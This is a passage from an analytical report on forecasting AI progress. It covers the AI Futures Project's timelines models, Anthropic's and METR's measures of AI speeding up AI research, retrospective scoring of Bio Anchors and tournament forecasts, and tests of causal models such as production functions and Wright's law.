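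The December version used METR's time horizon to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. The modellers chose a horizon at which coding would be fully automated, estimated the effective compute needed to reach it, and then simulated the growth of compute, labour and algorithms. The choice of horizon and the compute estimate both depend heavily on judgement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, cut the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one after seeing the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. He also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

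In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the date. One relates the leading developer's revenue to the ECI, since revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise. The other, which the modellers prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume uplift minus one grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.2, it would arrive about a year later. If the doubling time were instead 10 months, it would arrive 21 months later.

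This simple calculation is itself a trend line. The full model adds the effects of changes in compute, staff and automation, but gives similar dates. The three methods also agreed with one another, which the modellers found somewhat encouraging. However, the same people chose the parameters for all three, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it might have subconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing.

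In a comment on the model, the AI Futures Project describes the rate at which research taste improves as by far the most important parameter for how quickly AI improves after full automation. Kokotajlo estimated it at 3.0. Lifland estimated it at 2.1, then raised his estimate to 2.3 after seeing early results from a test of research taste.

In the December version, a modest change in an unmeasured parameter can make the difference between a temporary speed-up and an explosion. With Lifland's median parameters, and with taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got shorter instead. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, all the doublings that the equation allows fit into 40 months. If each takes 20% longer, only two fit into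 that time.

The August update also made this stage slower by simulating training runs explicitly. Researchers don't benefit from a better training method until they have trained a new model with it. The same delay limits amplification in Burtsev's equations.

The newest forecast is much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was about 2031 in December 2025, and by August 2026 he gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The latest change came mostly from a new estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. The group published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

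### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the most detailed public data on this question. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it reflects the quantity of code and not its quality.

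In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and people tend to overestimate this effect. In a METR survey, technical workers elsewhere reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. One METR experiment measured gains of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought that result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

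AI's gains are largest on tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. These results are strong evidence of skill at optimisation, but faster code for one small system doesn't make a whole research programme 52 times as productive.

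OpenAI has published less. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests OpenAI finds the work valuable, but the figure measures research input rather than output. The figure also casts doubt on the growth accounting behind the 15% threshold. An input with a tiny share of spending can grow 100-fold without much effect on the index, but its growth affects the index more as its share rises, so research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year.

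The broadest measure is the pace of AI progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. More recently, according to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, that share corresponds to a speedup of about 1.7 times. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, so its estimate doesn't clearly contradict Anthropic's finding.

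The gains shrink as the measure gets broader, from eight times as much code to perhaps four times as much output per person and about twice the pace of progress. Bottlenecks would produce this pattern, because engineers can write far more code but the company still has to review it, run experiments and train new models.

A twofold increase is still far more than an accounting model with historical trends would allow. Suppose that METR's figure refers to the growth of effective compute, and that training compute stayed on its fivefold trend. For effective compute to grow 1.7 times as fast in orders of magnitude, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 20-fold a year instead of threefold, which is 2.7 times its former pace on the same measure. If algorithmic progress rises in proportion to research effort, and the increase happened over 16 or more ECI points, each point added at most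 about 6% to research effort. This is below the 15% threshold, though it is again an average over a period in which the effect was growing.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that an AI-driven speed-up of this size is five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Three months before this calculation, the group had judged overall progress to be 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, with uplift further behind than most other measures. Either AI's effect on research grew very quickly between the two assessments, or at least one of the uplift estimates was wrong. A forecast that moves by more than a year because of one such estimate should have wide error bars.

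### The case for bottlenecks and the reply

The most common objection to these models is that AI is taking over only the easier parts of research. People still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and notice when an approach is failing. If those decisions limit progress, faster coding will add little.

Anthropic replies that most progress doesn't depend on rare insights. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is increasingly good at that work. Even if AI never develops good judgement, each researcher can direct many more projects. AI's judgement may also improve like its other skills. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models to propose the next step instead. A separate Claude that could see how the session turned out preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)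 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the proposal from Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64% of the time.

The comparison is unfair to people, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it uses only cases where the person's choice had room for improvement. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, but choosing the next step in a debugging session is a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme.

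Anthropic's reply also does little to answer the objection about compute. It attributes progress in large-scale research mostly to the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. If so, experimental compute will limit progress once AI labour is cheap. With a weight of one third on labour, even a 100-fold increase in labour would make research only 4.6 times faster if compute stayed the same. The gain would be smaller still if compute and labour were poor substitutes, and Whitfill and Wu's data were inconclusive on whether they are.

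Better research taste is a way around this limit because it yields more progress from the same number of experiments, which is why it has such a large effect in the AI Futures Model. The modellers also expect companies with abundant AI labour to shift towards research that needs less compute. Both effects are plausible, but no one has measured either at the scale of a frontier company. The strongest evidence against an immediate bottleneck is still METR's review of Anthropic, which outsiders can't check.

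Other bottlenecks may take longer to appear. Automated optimisation often finds the easy gains quickly and then slows. Data may limit progress if most improvement comes from better training data, although AI could help produce it. Politics could slow the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

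A randomised trial could directly measure how research effort responds to capabilities. An AI company would give some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare what they achieved with the same compute. With only a few teams, a 15% difference between models one ECI point apart would be hard to detect. The effect would be easier to detect with models five points apart, because the 15% threshold would compound to a doubling of research productivity and the 9% estimate to a gain of about 50%.

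## Scoring component forecasts against what happened

Forecasters can check an accounting model's yearly figures for spending, hardware and algorithmic efficiency long before they can score its forecast of transformative AI in, say, 2050. Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors in 2020, when she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and its yearly figures are now old enough to check. She was close on hardware prices and far too low on algorithmic progress.

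The scoring takes four steps:

1. Freeze the forecast. Write down each component's starting level, growth rate and interval as they stood on the publication date. Cotra revised her inputs in 2022, so the two versions need separate scores.
2. Score growth rates in log terms. The error is log₁₀(forecast growth) − log₁₀(observed growth), in OOM a year. Errors in this form add up across components, as the growth rates do.
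3. Score starting levels separately, because an error in a level stays the same size while an error in a growth rate gets larger every year.
4. Rerun the model with corrected inputs, first one at a time and then all together, to find which errors moved the result.

### What Bio Anchors forecast

Cotra asked when a developer could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. According to an early summary, *Biological Anchors*, she started by estimating how much computation the human brain does. She then estimated how much compute it would take to train a neural network that does as much computation, using 2020 methods. The answer depends on which comparison with biology is used, so she made six and weighted them by plausibility. Three assumed a brain-sized network that learns to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Another was based on the computation done by the brains of all animals throughout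 evolution.

Cotra combined this distribution of compute requirements with projections of algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and the cost of the largest training run. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the model gave a 46% chance of enough compute being affordable by 2050. Cotra's own median for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

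### Scores for the components

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the components of Cotra's forecast with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI in 2025 for a review of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. He judges that her forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close. The table shows her 2020 inputs next to later estimates. The yearly error for the cost forecast is the 2025 error spread over five years.

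| Component | Forecast in 2020 | Later estimate | Error (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32× a year (doubling every 2.5 years) | 1.35× a year | −0.01 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | about $400 million, for GPT-4.5 | +0.08 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3× a year | 3× a year | −0.36 |

Alexander also lists the length of training runs, which Cotra left out. The cost of a single run already reflects its length, so the omission is an error only if "spending" means the price of the whole cluster.

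For 2025, Cotra assumed a cost of $1 billion and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which gives a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run of that year, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Her result was close because she overestimated the cost and underestimated how much compute developers would get per dollar. These errors may not offset each other in later years, so scoring the components is useful even when their product is accurate.

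The algorithmic score is less certain than the hardware score because the later figure is itself an estimate. Whitfill's rough correction for selection bias would put the true rate slightly below Cotra's 1.3, but the other central estimates are all well above 1.3, so Cotra's forecast was probably far too low.

### Where the algorithmic error came from

Cotra relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012, on the ImageNet benchmark. The compute needed fell 44-fold over the period, halving about every 16 months, so efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

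Cotra then lowered the rate to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years, or a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year. Image classification has a clear benchmark that many researchers can work on directly, whereas nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component and that many readers would want to change her assumptions.

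Her forecast was too low by 0.36 OOM a year, and the adjustment accounts for about 0.11 of that. The other 0.25 is the gap between the ImageNet rate and threefold annual progress, so her forecast would have been far too low even if she had used the study's result unchanged. The only other systematic study she knew of suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, and even a 13-month halving time means progress of only 1.9 times a year.

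According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* support this, since the transformer's advantage over older designs grew when the target got harder. Forecasters who need a rate of progress for frontier models should therefore be wary of a rate measured on a target the field passed years ago.

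### How far a growth error moves the date

A small error in a yearly rate has a large effect when the requirement is far away. Alexander puts the requirement about 12 OOM above the models of 2020.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to cross 12 OOM | Arrival, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6× a year | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7× a year | 12 | 2032 |

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year and that the real figure was 10.7. The 3.6 is probably a slip. In his figures from Epoch AI, 3.6 is the growth of training compute alone, and multiplying it by threefold algorithmic progress gives roughly 10.7. Crox puts the original rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to 2.4 (1.41 for spending, 1.32 for FLOP per dollar and 1.3 for algorithms). A rate of 2.5 also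 puts the crossing in 2050, close to her published result.

The baseline dates also differ between sources. Alexander gives 2053 for Bio Anchors, which fits the model's 46% chance by 2050, but Cotra's personal median was 2050. Alexander gives 2043 for Davidson's model, while Crox gives 2040. Anyone who repeats the exercise should take the baseline from the original report or spreadsheet, because a three-year difference is large compared with some of the effects being measured.

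Errors in the starting level matter much less than errors in growth. In 2022, Cotra raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, after allowing for better chips, bulk discounts and higher utilisation. A tenfold change in level equals two and a half years of growth if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and only one year if it grows 10.7-fold.

Alexander argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. That correction raises growth from 2.5 to 5.8 times a year and cuts the time to the crossing from 30 years to 16. But raising only the growth of training compute, to 3.6 times a year, cuts it to 18 years. The corrections save 14 and 12 years separately but only 18 together, so whichever one a reviewer makes first will seem to explain most of the forecast's error.

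Unlike the algorithmic error, the compute error still depends partly on predictions about the future. Cotra's figure for the largest training run in 2025 was good. Any error would be in her expectation that training compute would grow only about 1.9 times a year after that, and it is too early to score a slowdown she projected over decades.

### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Crox changed the growth rates in Davidson's model and its estimate of how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could automate.

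| Inputs changed | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates | late 2034 |
| Current automation | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

For the growth rates he used Epoch AI's figures, four- to fivefold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency, or about 12-fold a year combined. In a causal model, algorithmic progress results from research, so he couldn't enter the threefold rate directly. He kept Davidson's return to research, in which one doubling of research inputs gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and raised the growth of those inputs to 2.4-fold a year. Since 2.4^1.25 is about 3, the simulation produces threefold progress a year.

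The second change rests on judgement. Crox assumed that systems such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. He pointed to tests in which models matched human researchers given a few hours, but acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. Davidson had put the gap between 1% and 100% automation at 6 orders of magnitude. Counting up from 2024 models instead of from biology lowered the compute requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 methods.

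The change based on judgement moves the date by eight years on its own, and the measured growth rates alone move it by a little over five. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone give late 2034. The 2030 figure is Crox's average over three scenarios, which give 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, and all three include his estimates of current automation.

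Crox's central scenario also forecasts that AI systems will be able to automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. Nobody measures that share directly, but automating 20% of tasks would make research about 1.25 times as fast if people still had to do the rest. METR recently estimated that AI had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which would correspond to automating 41% of tasks. The lowest measured speedups, 1.04 to 1.2 times in a METR experiment, would correspond to 4% to 17%.

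So by METR's newer estimate, at least one company has passed the milestone early. Crox also expected the overall pace of progress to barely change in 2026 and 2027, so if that estimate is right, his central scenario was too cautious about the effect of partial automation. His cost forecast already looks too low. He predicted that frontier models in 2027 would be trained in data centres costing about $10 billion, and later agreed that the data centres would very likely cost more.

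None of this confirms the dates of 2028 or 2030. They agree with what many forecasters now believe, but those forecasters have seen the same recent progress that Crox used to set his inputs, so the agreement shows only that a model can reproduce current opinion. Full automation has not happened yet, so no one has observed how much compute it takes.

### Whether one bad parameter was the problem

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was largely sound and that one badly estimated parameter spoiled the result. He thinks she was right that compute would drive progress and that better methods could usefully be expressed as a multiple of compute. Her strangest biological comparisons hardly mattered, he says, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. The forecast barely changes if only the most plausible comparison is used, a human brain that plans over hours to days. He allows that this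 may have been luck.

Critics reply that the growth rates were easier to forecast than the compute requirement, and nothing since 2020 has validated Cotra's estimate of that requirement. A chain of rough guesses works well when each guess is off by a factor of about two, because five such errors in random directions typically combine to a factor of less than five. The method fails if one of the guesses is unrelated to the quantity it is meant to estimate, and averaging it with other guesses doesn't help if they have the same fault. The critics' main example is the evolutionary comparison. Most of the computation it counts took place in nematode worms, and the critics see no reason why that should indicate how much compute it takes to build an AI.

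The critics also dispute that progress followed the path Cotra described. Much of the recent gain came from letting models use more compute while they answer, which doesn't count as training compute. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander considers this shift too small to matter over 12 orders of magnitude.

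The critics are right that the compute requirement remains untested, since spending, prices and even algorithmic efficiency can all match a forecast without providing any evidence that 10³² or 10³⁶ FLOP is enough. In Crox's rerun, lowering the requirement moved the date more than correcting the growth rates did, which also supports the critics. But errors in the requirement matter less when growth is faster. An error of 4 OOM shifts the date by ten years when effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year and by about four years when it grows 10.7-fold. Alexander's case is therefore stronger for a forecast made with today's growth rates than for the one Cotra published.

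Both sides could agree that the model was overconfident. It gave only about an 8% chance that enough compute would be affordable by 2030. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who had objected that Cotra used single values instead of distributions for variables such as the rate of algorithmic progress. If she had let that rate vary between 1.2x and 3x a year, the model would have given early dates more weight, and readers could have seen how much the forecast depended on her least researched input.

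One critic suspects that social pressure shaped the result, and that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs to keep a respectable date if she had started with faster algorithmic progress. Alexander doubts this because Cotra had so few studies to choose from. Nobody can settle the question now, but modellers can guard against the problem by publishing their inputs before they calculate a date.

### How a forecasting tournament did on the same inputs

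Cotra's inputs can also be compared with superforecasters' predictions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and 89 experts. About 30 of the superforecasters answered questions close to Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar converted their answers into the same units. The table's last column restates the growth rates given earlier as halving or doubling times.

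| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters (median) | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | about $400 million, for GPT-4.5 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 to 2.3 years |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2 years, until 2040 | 8.4 years | 7 to 10 months |
| Compute needed for fixed performance halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | about 8 months |

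The cost forecast was the first to fail. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost more than $40 million to train in 2022, so the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was probably already too low when the tournament closed. GPT-4.5 cost about 11 times their figure, which was 1.1 OOM too low, while Cotra's was 0.4 OOM too high. The superforecasters also expected 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate was already outside their 90% interval by 2023. Part of that gap is a difference in definitions, because the tournament asked about retail prices and large companies pay less.

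Their reasoning explains the misses. Many took the current cost of a training run and added a modest multiplier, and one argument for low spending was that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. Some used hardware data so out of date that they predicted future prices above those already available. The superforecasters beat Cotra only on algorithms, and they still predicted slower progress than occurred. That comparison is loose because the tournament asked about ImageNet.

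The forecasts of long-run growth rates can't be scored for decades, but they have the largest effect on the result. With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date in Bio Anchors moves from about 2050 to about 2090. When Hadshar did the same with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, its median moved from 2036 to 2065, or to 2052 with the experts' inputs. Most of the change came from lower growth in spending and, to a slightly lesser extent, in algorithmic efficiency. The superforecasters expected spending to grow 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range, extrapolated from past data, was 34% to 91%.

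Forecasters can supply inputs to a model without believing its output, so a score for the inputs isn't a score for their beliefs about that output. Bio Anchors gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with the superforecasters' inputs. The median superforecaster gave 3.75% when asked directly, using a definition based on economic growth above 15% a year. Most of them probably rejected the model's compute requirement or doubted that enough compute would lead to growth that fast, and data on chip prices can't show whether they were right.

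By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to four outcomes that occurred, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%. Across all resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that it beat the extrapolation.

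## Testing whether a causal model deserves trust

A causal model usually has more parameters than a trend line, and each one gives the modeller another way to match the past or to reach a date they already believe. The model deserves trust only if it passes tests that it could have failed. There are five worth running, in this order:

1. Check that the parameters come from data other than the series the model has to explain.
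2. Check that the data can tell the parameters apart, so that very different settings don't fit equally well.
3. Backtest the model against a plain trend line.
4. Push the inputs to extreme values and see whether the output still makes sense.
5. Fit rival models to the same data and compare their forecasts.

### A parameter from payroll data

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, which Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk published in January 2025, does unusually well on the first test. Its production function for AI research is

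Y = P × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of workers, and P is a productivity constant. The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to computing power.

Regressing output on the two inputs is an unreliable way to estimate α, because managers adjust their inputs when productivity changes. Jacob Marschak and William Andrews pointed this out in 1944, and economists have distrusted such regressions since. A company that finds a better method may buy more computers to exploit it, and the regression then attributes the method's effect to the computers. Whitfill raises a version of this problem in objecting to the usual estimates of algorithmic progress.

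Douglas and Verstyuk used payroll data instead. In competitive markets, labour's share of an industry's income equals the elasticity of its output to labour. Pay made up about 80% of the value added by the American scientific research industry in 2017, which leaves 0.20 for α, compared with about 0.45 for the whole American economy. They calculated K from official figures on computer investment and the price of computing, and took L from census counts of computer scientists and systems analysts. They fitted only P to the output data, and P moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope.

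Computing power doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled every ten. An elasticity of 0.2 gives a simple explanation for the gap. If the workforce is constant, output doubles once for every five doublings of computing power.

But the payroll figure, though independent of the data, covers every field of science, and AI companies spend their money very differently. For OpenAI, the same reasoning led Ho and Whitfill to a compute share of about two thirds. The weight given to compute affects the forecast. In the earlier example, where compute growth halves but staff growth doesn't, algorithmic progress eventually falls from 3 times a year to 1.9 times if compute has a weight of 0.67, but only to 2.5 times if it has a weight of 0.20.

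### What a high R-squared is worth

Douglas and Verstyuk compared the model's predictions with six measures of output. R-squared is the share of the variation in each measure that the model accounts for.

| Output measure | Observations | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Computer chess ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Index of machine learning benchmarks | 14 | 0.73 |
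| Language modelling benchmark | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification benchmark | 12 | 0.66 |

These fits look respectable, but any two series that rise steadily will fit each other fairly well. Suppose that the logarithm of output rises in a perfectly straight line and the model's prediction rises in another, with the same average level. If m is the model's growth rate divided by the true one, then

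R-squared = 1 − (1 − m)²

A model that predicts half the true growth rate scores 0.75. One that predicts only 42% of the true rate can still score 0.66, even though its forecast would be terrible.

The benchmark measures grow much faster than the model predicts. The index, which covers 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, doubles every 2.5 to 3 years. Chess ratings double at the same rate when converted to the same scale, and patents have also grown that quickly since 2012.

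Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing power, which they had assumed was constant, has risen. For example, Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computers in 2010 to 18% in 2022. That increase alone is too small, since it would only shorten the doubling time of computing power for AI from 2 years to 1.4, and the predicted doubling time of output from ten years to seven. They also cite a finding that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every six months over the same period. If all computing power for AI grew that fast, the model would predict a doubling of output every 2.5 years, which is close to the rate for benchmarks but much too fast for papers.

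This explanation is plausible, but it came after the model failed to fit. The model's main strength was that it had almost nothing to adjust, and it loses that strength if the modeller can choose AI's share of computing power to suit each measure.

The comparison with scaling laws has a similar weakness. The exponent on compute in a scaling law is usually between 0.05 and 0.15. Douglas and Verstyuk count this as further support for the production function because these values are close to its exponent of 0.20. But a thousandfold increase in compute raises output about fourfold with an exponent of 0.2 and only twofold with 0.1. The exponents also measure different things, since a scaling law holds methods fixed and the production function includes people inventing new ones.

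The production function fits the history much better than the assumption that AI progress keeps pace with computing power, but that is a weak baseline. A straight line through the logarithm of each output measure would be a stronger one, and would probably fit at least as well as the production function.

### Compute, staff and time have grown together

The second test is difficult because the inputs to AI research have all grown at once, so the data don't contain enough independent variation to separate their effects. Economists call this an identification problem. Suppose experimental compute has grown fivefold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Each row of this table fits that history perfectly.

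| Cause of algorithmic progress | Growth in efficiency so far | If compute growth halves | If staff growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 3× a year | 1.7× | 3× |
| Staff alone | 3× a year | 3× | 1.7× |
| Both, with equal elasticities | 3× a year | 2.1× | 2.5× |
| Neither, only the passage of time | 3× a year | 3× | 3× |

The last row is the accounting model. More years of data would not help a forecaster choose between the rows if all the trends continued. To separate the causes, researchers need cases in which the inputs did not grow together, such as a company that hired quickly while its compute stayed flat.

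Whitfill and Wu used variation in prices to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. They regressed the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Their estimate was 2.58 for raw compute and about zero for near-frontier experiments.

The first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with only the data since 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means compute and labour are complements, the opposite of their main finding for raw compute.

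The second version fits better, with an R-squared of 0.98 instead of 0.86, but much of that advantage comes from an assumption. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a fixed share of training compute, so training compute is both an explanatory variable and part of the quantity they were trying to explain, research compute per employee. The assumption also pushes the estimated elasticity towards zero, because training compute can explain most of the variation and leaves little for prices to explain.

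The uncertainty matters a lot once AI can do research. The table shows how much research effort would increase if AI made labour more plentiful while compute, or the number of near-frontier experiments, stayed fixed. In the table, compute has an initial weight of two thirds.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (main estimate for raw compute) | 20× | no limit |
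| 1 (the usual simplifying assumption) | 4.6× | no limit |
| 0.89 (with different compute prices) | 3.6× | about 30× |
| 0 (roughly the near-frontier estimate) | 1× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu also work out the conditions under which AI that fully replaces researchers could cause explosive growth in algorithmic efficiency with no extra compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the only requirement is that λ is greater than β in the Jones equation, meaning that the return to research is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, β has to be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. They find a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

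*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the return to research range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Returns that high would be enough for an intelligence explosion with an elasticity of 2.58, but not with one of 0.89. The paper describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. The choice of a single elasticity largely determines whether the model predicts an explosion, so a forecast should give results for values above and below 1.

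### Backtests from other technologies

Data on frontier AI cover too few years for many backtests, but other technologies have longer records. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They fitted six proposed laws to the data up to a given year, forecast later costs and measured the errors, then repeated this for every possible starting year.

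Two of the laws correspond to the two kinds of AI forecast. Under a generalised version of Moore's law, cost falls at a constant rate over time, as a component does in an accounting model. Under Wright's law, cost depends on the total number of units produced so far, usually because manufacturers learn by making things. Wright's law is a simple causal model because a change in production changes the rate of progress.

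Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good. Nagy and colleagues found that this was because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology. If production grows at a constant rate, a law based on production and a law based on time give nearly the same forecast. Forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws.

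Moore's law and Wright's law would make different predictions if production stopped growing. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every four years and cost halving every eight. If annual production then levels off, Moore's law still predicts that cost will halve over the next eight years, while Wright's law predicts a fall of only 35%. Nagy and colleagues had few such cases because annual production rarely fell much in their data. AI forecasters have the same difficulty with compute, which has grown almost without interruption.

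Their results also suggest caution about hybrid models. One of the six laws, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined the effects of time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on later data, which is a sign of overfitting. Time and cumulative production had moved together, so small chance variations in the data determined how much progress the model attributed to each. A law that combined annual and cumulative production also did worse over long periods, probably because of its extra parameter.

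These tests concern the cost of a unit, which is much easier to define than AI capability. They are still good evidence that a correct causal variable may improve forecasts only a little while trends last, and that adding a second one can make forecasts worse.

### Where the plain trend line fails

The usual baseline for forecasts of AI capability is the trend in METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested models released since 2019 on 170 tasks and found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They are more confident in this growth rate than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

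The slope had probably changed by the time the trend was published. Among models from 2024, the horizon doubled every 143 days. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 with a horizon of about 110 minutes, was further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). A forecaster starting from o3 would expect a one-month horizon (167 working hours) at the end of 2028 using the long-run doubling time, or in November 2027 using the 143-day one.

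Later data help only a little in telling the two trends apart. Extrapolated from o3, the slower trend predicts a horizon of 3.9 hours for late November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and the faster one predicts 5.4 hours. METR's estimate for that model was nearly five hours, which is closer to the faster trend, but the error bars on a single model's estimate are too wide to rule out either.

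So a trend line also depends on a judgement about which years to include. The line itself doesn't show whether faster growth will last. METR raised the possibility that training models to act as agents produced a one-time gain, in which case growth would slow again once developers had used it up.

The model of compute slowdowns wouldn't have predicted the change either, unless compute growth had also accelerated, because it makes the time horizon's growth proportional to compute growth. A feedback loop could in principle produce an acceleration, but AI gave researchers little measurable help in 2024, so the loop is a poor explanation for this one.

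METR's task set also limits how far the trend line can be measured. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the longest task in the original set took people about 30 hours. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach 30 hours in November 2026. METR has since updated the set, but long tasks are expensive to build and to time with human workers. Near the limit, a real acceleration and an error in a few hard tasks can look the same, so results there can't prove that a causal model forecasts better than the trend line.

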